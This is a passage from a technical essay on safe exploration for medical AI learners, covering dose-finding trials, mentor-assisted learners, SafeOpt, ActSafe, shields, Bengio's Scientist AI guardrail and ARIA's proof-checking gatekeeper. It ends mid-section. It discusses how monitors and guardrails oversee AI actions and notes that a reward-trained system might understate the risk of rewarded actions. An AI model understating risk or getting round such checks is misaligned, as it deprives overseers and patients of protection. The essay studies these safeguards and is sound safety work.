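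The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment can bring the learner's value arbitrarily close to 1, which would mean near-perfect rewards from then on. This assumption, called No Heaven, is easy to accept in medicine, where some patients die even with the best care.

The central step of the proof shows that the learner must try everything. Suppose that, in a situation that keeps recurring, the learner gives ten times the usual dose on nine occasions and never again. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one until the tenth overdose, after which every reward is perfect forever. This world is absurd but computable, so an asymptotically optimal learner has to do well in it too. The learner has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and never gives the tenth overdose. By the No Heaven assumption, the gap between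 its rewards in the second world and the perfect rewards it could have had never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any course of action and any number of tries, so the learner must repeat every course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.

The rest is short. Suppose that opportunities to cause some event keep arising, and that the right course of action causes it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time. The probability that $k$ separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most

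$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

which goes to zero as $k$ grows. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, it is about 5% after 300 attempts. So, with probability 1, any event you care to name either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed probability eventually stop arising. For weakly optimal learners, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version.

If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. But the theorem covers any event, including a fatal overdose. Such learners exist, at least in theory. One is Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks a possible world at random, in proportion to how probable it currently seems, and acts for a while as if that world were real.

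The theorem has limits that matter for medicine. It sets no timescale, so a disaster that is certain in the long run might still be millions of patients away. It also does not cover learners that explore for a while and then stop, since they are not asymptotically optimal.

Making a disaster inaccessible can also be desirable. Cohen and colleagues call a learner that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated" because, for an advanced agent in the real world, this would mean a large loss of abilities. But engineers might deliberately build an infusion pump that cannot deliver a lethal dose. A fatal overdose is then inaccessible from the start, so the learner can try everything the pump allows without causing one.

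The proof's most important assumption is that the learner cannot rule out any computable world in advance. Anyone who knows a little pharmacology would rule out a world where the tenth overdose brings perfect health. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He relied on prior knowledge and never tested the idea, so he never fully settled the question. An asymptotically optimal learner is not allowed to rely on prior knowledge in this way.

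### Learners that stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal learner behaves more like the child. It gives each possible world a probability, updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, does this for all computable worlds at once. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Orseau later called this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its present strategy is good enough and that exploring further isn't worthwhile.

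Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always pays 0.5. The risky action pays 0 until some unknown step, after which it pays 1 forever, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts paying. There is a 25% chance that it pays from the very first step. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the risky action once at the start, and going back to the safe one if it fails, is worth

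$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5\approx 0.59$$

which beats the 0.5 from always playing safe. Now suppose the learner tries the risky action at step 100 and it still pays nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.46$$

The learner stops exploring. If the risky action starts giving reward at step 150, the learner will never find out, and will get half the reward it could have had from then on. In medicine, it would settle for a mediocre treatment and miss a better one. Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable, given what happens to learners that keep exploring.

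Whether a learner explores at all, and when it stops, depends on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes an agent follow almost any fixed policy. The prior puts nearly all its weight on worlds in which departing from the policy brings zero reward forever, so the agent follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. Its experience can't correct the mistake, because worlds with and without this penalty look the same until the agent departs from the policy.

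A medical model could fail in the same way if, in the five-dose trial, it wrongly treated every dose above dose 2 as lethal. A learner that trusted the model would never give dose 3, the maximum tolerated dose, and so would never see evidence that the model was wrong.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, eases this kind of problem. But the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to Thompson sampling, so the exploration that makes the learner less timid also brings back the danger.

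### Three ways to escape

Plaut and colleagues sort the ways to avoid the Heaven or Hell problem into three groups: assume that every error is recoverable, give the learner prior knowledge, or let it ask for outside help.

Assuming that errors are recoverable is reasonable for Oralytics, the toothbrushing system, and for learners that practise in a simulator, but not for a new cancer drug. Methods that use prior knowledge typically need a lot of it. Some are given an exact description of which actions cause catastrophe. Others start with a policy known to be safe and also assume that the environment resets from time to time.

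Kosoy argues that a learner cannot avoid traps without prior knowledge, but that this requirement is not demanding for tasks people can already do, because people have the knowledge. The hard part is passing it to the learner. Programmers can write it down as a formal specification, or the learner can get outside help by consulting a person while it works. Kosoy prefers consultation, since much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise.

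### What asking for help can guarantee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given the evidence so far. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.

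Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a large, permanent penalty. The mentor had the locations of the traps and moved at random while avoiding them. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor, and more than Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed about 7% of its steps to the mentor. This is a small test with an unusually well-informed mentor. They also stress that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still end up in disaster by taking an action it wrongly estimates to be best.

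A mentor alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Asking about one section gives no information about the others. The learner never asks about most sections, so it must guess in them, and a fixed share of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

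This result does not hold if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell showed in 2024 that the learner can then avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor. They left open whether it could also earn high rewards when some mistakes are permanent, and Plaut and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can.

This result relies on an assumption called local generalization. If $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in situation $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there, then for some constant $L$

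$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

The further apart $s$ and $s'$ are, the riskier it may be to reuse the mentor's advice from one in the other. The full theorem makes the same kind of assumption about the probabilities of the next state. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a learner that compared spots only by size. The learner would need a description of the patient in which those two spots counted as very different.

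In this method, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the learner looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the learner asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then to keep improving. Asking in unfamiliar situations limits the damage from any one mistake, and learning keeps the number of mistakes low.

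The drawback is the large number of questions the learner has to ask. The bound on questions grows as fast as the bound on total regret, as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ when $n$ measurements describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound allows 100,000 questions in a million decisions if two measurements describe a patient, and about 530,000 if ten do. It is this large because the learner has to cover the space of possible patients with examples. Halving the distance between examples takes $2^n$ times as many, or 1,024 times for ten measurements. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing records could supply many of these examples.

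The learner must also see everything relevant about the current situation, measure similarity perfectly and know in advance a set of policies that includes the mentor's. Doctors rarely have complete information about a patient. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Kosoy's advisor

The learner in Kosoy's 2019 result needs to ask far fewer questions, but it starts with more knowledge. It has a finite list of candidate worlds, each with a finite number of states and actions and a description of how an advisor would behave there. One entry on the list must be correct. The learner picks a candidate at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that candidate. However, it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action in every world still on the list, and otherwise lets the advisor act. As evidence comes in, it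 removes worlds that have become too improbable.

The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The learner can then approach the best possible performance even if the advisor is mediocre. By contrast, Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their learner will do about as well as its mentor.

If the planning horizon becomes 16 times longer, Kosoy's bound on the number of questions doubles, while the bound of Plaut and colleagues grows about 14-fold for patients described by ten measurements.

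However, Kosoy's bounds also grow with the number of candidate worlds, $N$, slightly faster than $N^{1.5}$, and $N$ can be enormous. Suppose doctors describe patients by ten yes-or-no features, and a drug may be safe or unsafe for each of the 1,024 combinations. There are then $2^{1024}$ possible worlds. The learner needs a way to discard most of them before it starts, so Kosoy's method works best when somebody already has a good idea of how the drug behaves.

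### When no doctor knows the answer

A first-in-human trial is a hard case for all these methods, because no mentor yet knows which doses are safe. In the five-dose trial, Kosoy's advisor would have to avoid doses 4 and 5 but sometimes choose dose 3, and a doctor could do that only by luck.

A guarantee that compares the learner with its mentor doesn't solve the problem either. If a cautious doctor never goes above dose 2, a learner that matches the doctor will be safe but may never find the better dose. If a bold doctor gives dose 4, the learner can match the doctor and still cause severe toxicity in 40% of patients. Local generalization doesn't help, because it applies the mentor's advice for one patient to similar patients and gives no information about a dose the mentor has never given.

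Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if there is no mentor whose actions are almost always safe. Taken strictly, that advice could rule out many first trials of new drugs. Researchers run such trials anyway, with consent and monitoring, because refusing to test new drugs would also lead to deaths.

Doctors who don't know the right dose can still help by choosing a low starting dose, recognising early symptoms and stopping treatment. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous course of action simply because it is complex and unfamiliar, even if the mentor would not recognise the danger when asked. For example, a doctor who cannot say whether dose 4 is safe may still decline to give it because nobody has tested it. For a new drug, copying what doctors do may therefore be safer than asking them to approve or reject a machine's proposals.

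A learner could also treat milder harms as a warning. Plaut and colleagues leave this kind of learning out of their present model but suggest it for future work, giving the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious but non-fatal case of food poisoning. In a dose-finding trial, a learner might avoid dose 4 after seeing moderate side effects at dose 3, but only if it already has some model of how the effects of one dose relate to those of the next.

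## How a model rules out an action before it is tried

A learner with a prior world model can test each action for safety before taking it. The test has five steps:

1. Estimate the patient's current state from the available measurements.
2. Use the model to predict which states could follow from the candidate action.
3. Add up the probabilities of the states that count as harm.
4. Compare the total with the safety threshold, the highest predicted probability of harm at which an action is still allowed.
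5. Allow the action, bar it or refer it to a person.

If $\delta$ is the threshold, the actions that pass in state $s$ are

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a : P(\text{harm}\mid s,a)\le\delta\}$$

### The threshold test

Suppose a drug leaves the body through the kidneys. It seriously harms 2% of patients with healthy kidneys and 50% of patients with failing ones, and a patient's records suggest a 10% chance of kidney failure. The predicted probability of harm is

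$$0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.50=6.8\%$$

A threshold of 5% rules out the drug. If a blood test then shows that the kidneys are healthy, the predicted risk falls to 2% and the drug is allowed.

Some harm takes more than one step to appear. Suppose a high dose of another drug harms 2% of patients at once and strains the livers of a further 30%. The next standard dose harms 20% of patients with strained livers and 1% of the others. Looking one step ahead, the high dose passes with a 2% risk. Looking two steps ahead, the risk is

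$$0.02+0.30\times 0.20+0.68\times 0.01\approx 8.7\%$$

and the test bars it. Longer rollouts catch more delayed harm, although errors in the model also grow with each step.

The system can refer actions close to the threshold to a person. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes such an arrangement for language-model agents that coordinate care, in which a separate supervisory layer monitors the agent and escalates doubtful cases. The thresholds and escalation routes depend on how urgent the work is. Referral helps only if the person has information the model lacks, such as a patient's bad reaction to a related drug.

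People also have to choose the threshold. A 25% risk may be acceptable for a side effect that patients recover from, but not for death. The threshold also has to be lower when treating a patient involves many decisions, because the small risks from each decision add up.

### The five-dose trial with a model

In the five-dose trial, the limit on severe toxicity is 25% and the true rates are 2%, 5%, 15%, 40% and 70%. The table shows what happens if a model bars some of the doses and the learner spreads 100 patients evenly over the rest.

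| Doses barred | Patients per remaining dose | Expected severe toxicities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 15.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 33.3 | 7.3 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 50 | 3.5 |

A model that bars the top two doses therefore prevents about 19 of the 26 injuries. If it bars only dose 5, about 15 or 16 patients still suffer severe toxicity, ten of them on dose 4. Barring doses 3, 4 and 5 leaves the fewest injuries, but then the trial can't find the maximum tolerated dose, and later patients may get a weaker treatment than they could have had.

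The model's numbers don't have to be exact. The test would bar dose 4 whether the model put its toxicity at 30% or 90%. But a model that halved every rate would put it at 20%, and the test would allow the dose.

### Model-predictive planning

When treatment takes many steps, a learner can use the model to search for the best plan among those that are safe enough. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, give the standard form of this constrained planning problem:

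$$\max_{a_{t:t+H}} J^M(a_{t:t+H})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^M_c(a_{t:t+H})<d_M$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is a sequence of actions up to a planning horizon $H$. $J^M$ is the total reward that the model predicts for the sequence, $J^M_c$ is the total cost it predicts, and $d_M$ is the limit on that cost. If the cost is 1 when the patient is first harmed and 0 at all other times, the undiscounted total cost is the model's predicted probability of harm within the horizon, so the constraint rules out any plan for which this probability exceeds $d_M$.

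This avoids the problem Zhao raised with large negative rewards, because no gain elsewhere makes up for breaking the constraint. Cost still needs a careful definition, because an expected cost of 0.1 could mean that 10% of patients suffer a harm of size 1, or that 1% suffer a harm of size 10.

In model-predictive control, the learner carries out only the first action of the best plan, then observes the new state and plans again. A doctor does much the same when giving one dose, checking the blood results and reconsidering. Frequent replanning limits how far the patient can drift from the model's predictions before the learner notices, but it can't undo a harmful first action.

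SPOWL, a system by Latyshev and his co-authors, trains a cautious policy alongside its world model to use as a fallback. It simulates many action sequences and looks for ones with predicted reward at least as high as the cautious policy's average and predicted harm no higher. It then takes the planned action only if it estimates that the action is at least as rewarding as the cautious policy's choice and no more harmful. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy. In a hospital, standard treatment could serve as the fallback.

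The comparison depends on learned estimates, so the same error could make a dangerous plan look better than standard treatment. In tests on simulated robots, SPOWL came close to zero safety violations. But it learned its model by acting, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may have to visit unsafe states to build an accurate model, yet can avoid those states perfectly only if it already knows all the hazards.

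### ReQueST and the definition of harm

All these calculations assume somebody has defined harm. Programmers can write a list of bad outcomes, but they may leave some out. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) presented an early way to learn the definition from a person without first causing the harm.

Their method, ReQueST, starts with a model of the possible starting states and a model of how actions change them. It uses these to generate four kinds of imagined behaviour:

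- behaviour on which several learned reward models disagree most, where a person's rating is most informative;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can expose bad actions that the reward model wrongly favours;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which is likely to include dangers;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has already rated.

The person rates each step, and a neural network learns to predict the ratings. Once the person is satisfied with its predictions, a planner uses the network to choose real actions.

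In one test, an agent had to cross a two-dimensional space to a goal. During training it started in the lower left corner, far from a trap in the upper right. Methods that collected data by acting found the goal but never learned about the trap. When the agent started in the upper right instead, these methods crashed in roughly 70–90% of runs. With enough ratings, ReQueST's crash rate fell to zero. The raters were simulated, and Leike and Reddy tested the method only in simple virtual settings, including a car-racing game.

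A doctor could similarly rate an imagined course of treatment in which a patient's blood pressure collapses, without any real patient going through it. The rating would establish that the collapse is bad, but the prediction that dose 4 causes it has to come from the model of the patient. ReQueST can learn this model from random behaviour or from safe demonstrations by experts, but only the demonstrations would be acceptable in a hospital.

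### SafeOpt and pessimism

A model's best estimate can pass the threshold test even when the estimate is very uncertain. In the background section's example, three unharmed patients are enough to bring a dose's estimated toxicity within the 25% limit, but the 95% upper bound on the rate is still 53%. A pessimistic learner compares this upper bound with the limit and therefore bars the dose.

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is built on this idea. It models an unknown function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, including untried ones. The margin is small near settings the learner has tried and grows with distance from them. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes the safe set in terms of upper confidence bounds. For a harm rate, the bound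 at setting $x$ after $n$ tries is

$$u_n(x)=\mu_n(x)+\beta_n\sigma_n(x)$$

where $\mu_n$ is the estimate, $\sigma_n$ is its uncertainty and $\beta_n$ controls the degree of caution. The safe set contains every setting for which $u_n(x)\le\delta$.

The learner begins with at least one setting already known to be safe. Each result reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings, which can bring some of them into the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applies a modified SafeOpt to small drones, explains that the learner chooses its next trial from the safe settings that could be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set. It picks the most uncertain of these, which usually lies near the edge of the safe set. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports the use of a successor, StageOpt, on patients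 with spinal cord injuries.

A pessimistic learner needs an assumption that links the risks of different doses. If each dose had an independent uniform prior, ten patients would have to take a dose unharmed before the 95% upper bound on its risk of harm fell below 25%, so the learner could not treat even the first patient.

One such link is a smoothness bound, a limit on how much the harm rate can change between neighbouring settings. Suppose the learner in the five-dose trial starts at dose 1 and can perfectly measure the toxicity of any dose it tries. The largest true rise between neighbouring doses is 30 percentage points, from dose 4 to dose 5. With a correct bound of 30 points, the learner can conclude only that the rate at dose 2 is at most 32%, so it never leaves dose 1. With an incorrect bound of 10 points, it moves up to dose 2 and then dose 3, calculates that the rate at dose 4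 is at most 25%, and gives dose 4, although the true rate there is 40%.

Smaller steps between doses help. Suppose the trial adds a dose halfway between each pair, and toxicity rises evenly from one original dose to the next. The correct bound is then a rise of 15 percentage points per step. The learner can climb to dose 3, where the rate is 15%, but it stops there because the rate at the next dose could reach 30%. SafeOpt therefore suits treatments that doctors can adjust in small steps, provided someone has a good idea of how quickly the danger can rise.

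### ActSafe

SafeOpt chooses among a small number of adjustable settings. ActSafe, the 2025 system of As and colleagues, extends the approach to policies that make many decisions. It learns a world model and keeps a set $\mathcal{Q}_n$ of versions that are plausible given the data so far. After an initial exploration stage, it chooses its policy $\pi$ by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}_n}J_r(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{f'\in\mathcal{Q}_n}J_c(\pi,f')\le d$$

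The two models in this formula, $f$ and $f'$, can differ. ActSafe calculates a policy's reward under the most favourable plausible model and its cost under the least favourable one. It will try a policy that might work very well, but only if the policy's expected cost is at or below the limit $d$ under every plausible model.

In its first stage, ActSafe chooses safe policies whose effects are most uncertain, without using the task's reward. The best policy may lie outside the initial set of policies known to be safe, and a learner that only maximized reward might never collect the data needed to show that the best policy is safe.

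Yarden As and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ActSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. Within a finite number of episodes, it also finds a policy close to the best one it can reach safely. The proof requires an initial set of safe policies and bounds on how sharply costs and state changes can vary. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a treatment policy could stay within it and still injure some patients.

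In two simple simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. A version without pessimism and an exploration method with no safety constraint both incurred safety costs, but they reached higher rewards than ActSafe.

As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on simulated robots that navigate by camera images. It broke the safety limit much less than the three methods they compared it with, but scored slightly below one of them, LAMBDA, on the tasks. However, every system in these tests first had 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety did not count. At one decision every four hours, that would be about 33,000 days of patient care. As and colleagues point out that this was under 5% of all the data, and that developers could collect it in a controlled setting. Developers of a hospital system would have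 to use a simulator or existing records.

The camera version also measures model uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. Young showed that this measure is unreliable, so the mathematical guarantee does not automatically apply to the camera version.

### Shields

A shield checks each action against formal rules and blocks any that could break them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields automatically from a simplified model of the environment and a set of rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, so engineers can add one to a learner they don't fully understand.

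Good shields also check later steps, because a permitted action can lead to a situation in which every further action breaks a rule. Suppose patients must not stop drug A suddenly or take it with drug B. If a patient needs drug B for an operation tomorrow, starting drug A today breaks neither rule but leaves no permitted action tomorrow, so the shield should bar drug A today.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a stricter version that allows only actions software can prove safe. Engineers describe the system in a logic that handles both discrete decisions and continuous change, such as a drug concentration falling over time. Existing tools can then turn the description into a program that checks actions as the system runs.

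The proof applies to the model, and the real patient may differ from it. The 2017 paper says the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of unsafe actions, but argues that this is unavoidable when the set of safe actions depends on the situation. In most of its experiments, shielding also improved learning. However, As and colleagues point out that, in general, a filter that replaces unsafe actions can keep a learner safe while making its exploration arbitrarily bad.

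In the five-dose trial, a shield with the rule "never give dose 4 or 5" would work perfectly, but someone would first have to know that the rule was right.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a separate AI system with no goals of its own, called Scientist AI, to decide whether another AI system's proposed action should go ahead. Scientist AI would calculate the probability that the action causes various harms, and would allow it only if the risks were within limits that people had set. The paper mentions medical treatment as one area where the stakes call for trustworthy AI.

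The separation exists because a system trained to get results might learn to understate the risk of actions that bring reward. Scientist AI's training would never reward it for what happens after it makes a prediction. Its training data would also distinguish claims from facts. If a company announced that its drug was safe, the system would learn that the company had said so and would separately estimate whether it was true.

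Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the rule for blocking an output. If $H$ is the harmful event and $Q$ is the system's predicted probability, the guardrail withholds the output when

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ge\alpha$$

where $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of the event and $\alpha$ is the threshold. The rule measures the harm added by acting, so it does not blame a treatment for deaths that would have happened anyway.

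If doctors applied the same rule to treatments, using log-odds could block a treatment that adds little risk and allow one that adds much more. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the rule would block the first treatment and allow the second, even though the second causes a hundred times as many extra injuries. Being this strict about rare events may make sense for catastrophes, but a hospital would probably want to limit the added probability directly.

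The rule also assumes that withholding an action is the cautious choice. For a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, withholding treatment can be fatal. Bengio and his co-authors say that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis of the threshold, and that a system that takes actions needs a safe default.

They also prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores before training starts, and the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. They argue that both are small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them.

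A fatal overdose requires only one wrong approval, so this argument gives little protection against it. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, which are the main worry with a new drug. A paper listed on Pietro Greiner's Mila profile page deals with that problem more directly. It derives limits on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, by searching for theories that are both cautious and plausible. The approach resembles SafeOpt's pessimism, and the paper doesn't settle how to turn it into a practical guardrail.

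Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the guardrail as a simple check that rejects any proposed action likely to cause harm. The 2026 safety paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but it does not provide a finished algorithm and leaves the main empirical tests for later. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

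### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started with a more mathematical plan, proposed in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system operate only with a proof that the probability of seriously unsafe consequences stays below a set limit. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise definition of safety. An AI system would then search for the proof, and a separate program would check it. The proof would cover every starting condition in a defined range, not just the sample that ordinary testing covers.

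People would still have to audit the model, because even a correct proof does not protect anyone if the model is wrong. Dalrymple named clinical trials as a possible early application.

ARIA later funded a project on trial design. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced that it would work with Nobuko Yoshida's computer science group at Oxford on a system that recommends good practice to trial designers and gives verifiable safety guarantees. Advising designers is a more limited task than approving or barring doses for individual patients. The announcement describes the project's aims and reports no results.

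*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a programming language for trial protocols and statistical plans. For supported designs, its software can prove claims about the false-positive rate or the chance of detecting a real effect, including in trials with planned stopping rules. The proofs hold under stated assumptions, and the clinical trial in the case study could be only partly encoded. A proof that a trial has a 5% false-positive rate does not show whether dose 4 is toxic. But a similar proof could, in principle, show that a rule for raising doses exposes few patients to toxic doses under every dose-response curve in a given family.

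ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning. It explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general AI models were improving so quickly that many of the required abilities would probably arrive anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

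The £59 million programme now focuses its applications on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let first-round projects finish. Ammann still lists clinical trial design among the areas that could benefit. Kosoy, who proved the result about learners with an advisor, leads one of the programme's theory projects.

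### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What it needs before it can act safely |
|---|---|
| Model-predictive planning | A model of how actions change the patient's state, a definition of harm, a limit and preferably a safe fallback |
| ReQueST | Models of starting states and of the effects of actions, and a person who can recognise harm in imagined behaviour |
| SafeOpt | At least one safe setting, a limit and an assumption about how similar neighbouring settings are |
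| ActSafe | A first set of safe policies, bounds on how sharply costs and state changes vary, and, for camera images, a warm-up period |
| Shields | Formal rules and a model of which actions could break them |
| Scientist AI | Training data that separate claims from facts, a definition of harm, a threshold and a safe default |
| ARIA's gatekeeper | An audited mathematical model, a formal definition of safety and a proof that the system meets it |

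For a new drug, a first action that is probably safe is the easiest of these to provide, since researchers can use animal data to choose a low starting dose. They can usually also assume that toxicity rises with the dose. How steeply it rises is much harder to know in advance, and a learner at dose 3 needs to know this to tell whether dose 4 would bring a small increase in toxicity or a dangerous one.

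## Dose-escalation trials: a small prior model used on people

After a phase 1 trial has treated a few patients at dose 3, the researchers have to decide whether the results justify giving dose 4. Some trials use a fixed rule and others use a statistical model. Both assume that the first dose is probably safe (a judgement that has occasionally been badly wrong) and that toxicity rises with the dose. The model adds a guess about how steeply it rises.

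### The 3+3 rule

Most cancer trials have used a rule called 3+3. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, describe the steps:

1. Give the dose to three patients.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, move up to the next dose.
3. If exactly one does, give the same dose to three more patients, and move up only if all three escape.
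4. If two or more patients at a dose have one, treat that dose as too toxic and go back down.

The maximum tolerated dose is then the highest dose that at least five of six patients tolerated. If only three patients have received it, three more receive it before the trial ends.

If a dose causes severe toxicity in a fraction $p$ of patients, the probability that the trial moves past it is

$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2\times(1-p)^3$$

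The first term is the probability that none of the first three patients is harmed, and the second is the probability that exactly one of them is harmed and the next three are not. At dose 4 of the running example, where $p$ is 0.4, the sum is 0.216 + 0.432 × 0.216, or about 31%.

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of severe toxicity | 2% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of passing the dose once the trial reaches it | 99.5% | 97% | 81% | 31% | 3% |
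| Chance that the trial reaches the dose | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 79% | 24% |

About four in five trials give dose 4 to at least one patient, and one in four give dose 5. The rule recommends the right dose, dose 3, about 58% of the time. In 18% of trials it recommends dose 4, missing a hazard that every patient in the next phase would then face. In most of the rest it recommends a dose that is too low.

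A trial under this rule has 17 patients on average, about three of whom suffer severe toxicity. If 100 patients are spread evenly over the doses, 26 are expected to suffer it. Most of the difference comes from the smaller number of patients, because the risk per patient falls only from 26% to 19%.

The rule also uses only results from the current dose, so a toxicity at dose 2 has no effect on the decision at dose 4. Nobody sets its safety threshold directly. Researchers generally take the implied limit to be 33%, but James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models for dose-escalation phase 1 oncology*, note that published estimates range from 17% to 33%.

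### The continual reassessment method

John O'Quigley and colleagues introduced the continual reassessment method (CRM) in 1990. It starts from the skeleton, the statisticians' guesses at each dose's toxicity rate. A common version then lets a single unknown number, $a$, bend the whole curve:

$$p_i(a)=s_i^{\exp(a)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the skeleton's rate for dose $i$ and $p_i(a)$ is the adjusted rate. If $a$ is 0, the skeleton is right. A negative $a$ makes the exponent smaller than 1, which raises every rate because the rates are between 0 and 1. A positive $a$ lowers every rate.

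The learner's prior belief about $a$ is usually a normal distribution with mean 0. With the variance of 1.34 that James and colleagues used, the prior's 95% range for a dose with a skeleton rate of 25% runs from almost zero to 87%. The prior constrains the shape of the curve much more tightly, because changing $a$ can move the curve up or down but cannot make toxicity jump between doses 3 and 4 if the skeleton has a gentle slope there.

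After each patient or small group, Bayes' theorem updates the belief:

$$\text{new belief in }a\;\propto\;\text{old belief in }a\times\prod_j p_{i_j}(a)^{y_j}\,(1-p_{i_j}(a))^{1-y_j}$$

where $i_j$ is the dose patient $j$ took, and $y_j$ is 1 if the patient had a dose-limiting toxicity and 0 otherwise. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target. Some trials instead take the highest dose below a limit. The trial might end once six patients have taken the same dose and the model recommends it for a seventh.

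In its original form, the method picks the first patient's dose from the skeleton alone, so a bad guess could put that patient on a dangerous dose. Most trials now begin with a cautious stage that Steven Goodman and colleagues proposed in 1995. One to three patients take the lowest dose, and the trial moves up one dose at a time until the first dose-limiting toxicity. After that, the trial uses the model to choose doses.

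### One update by hand

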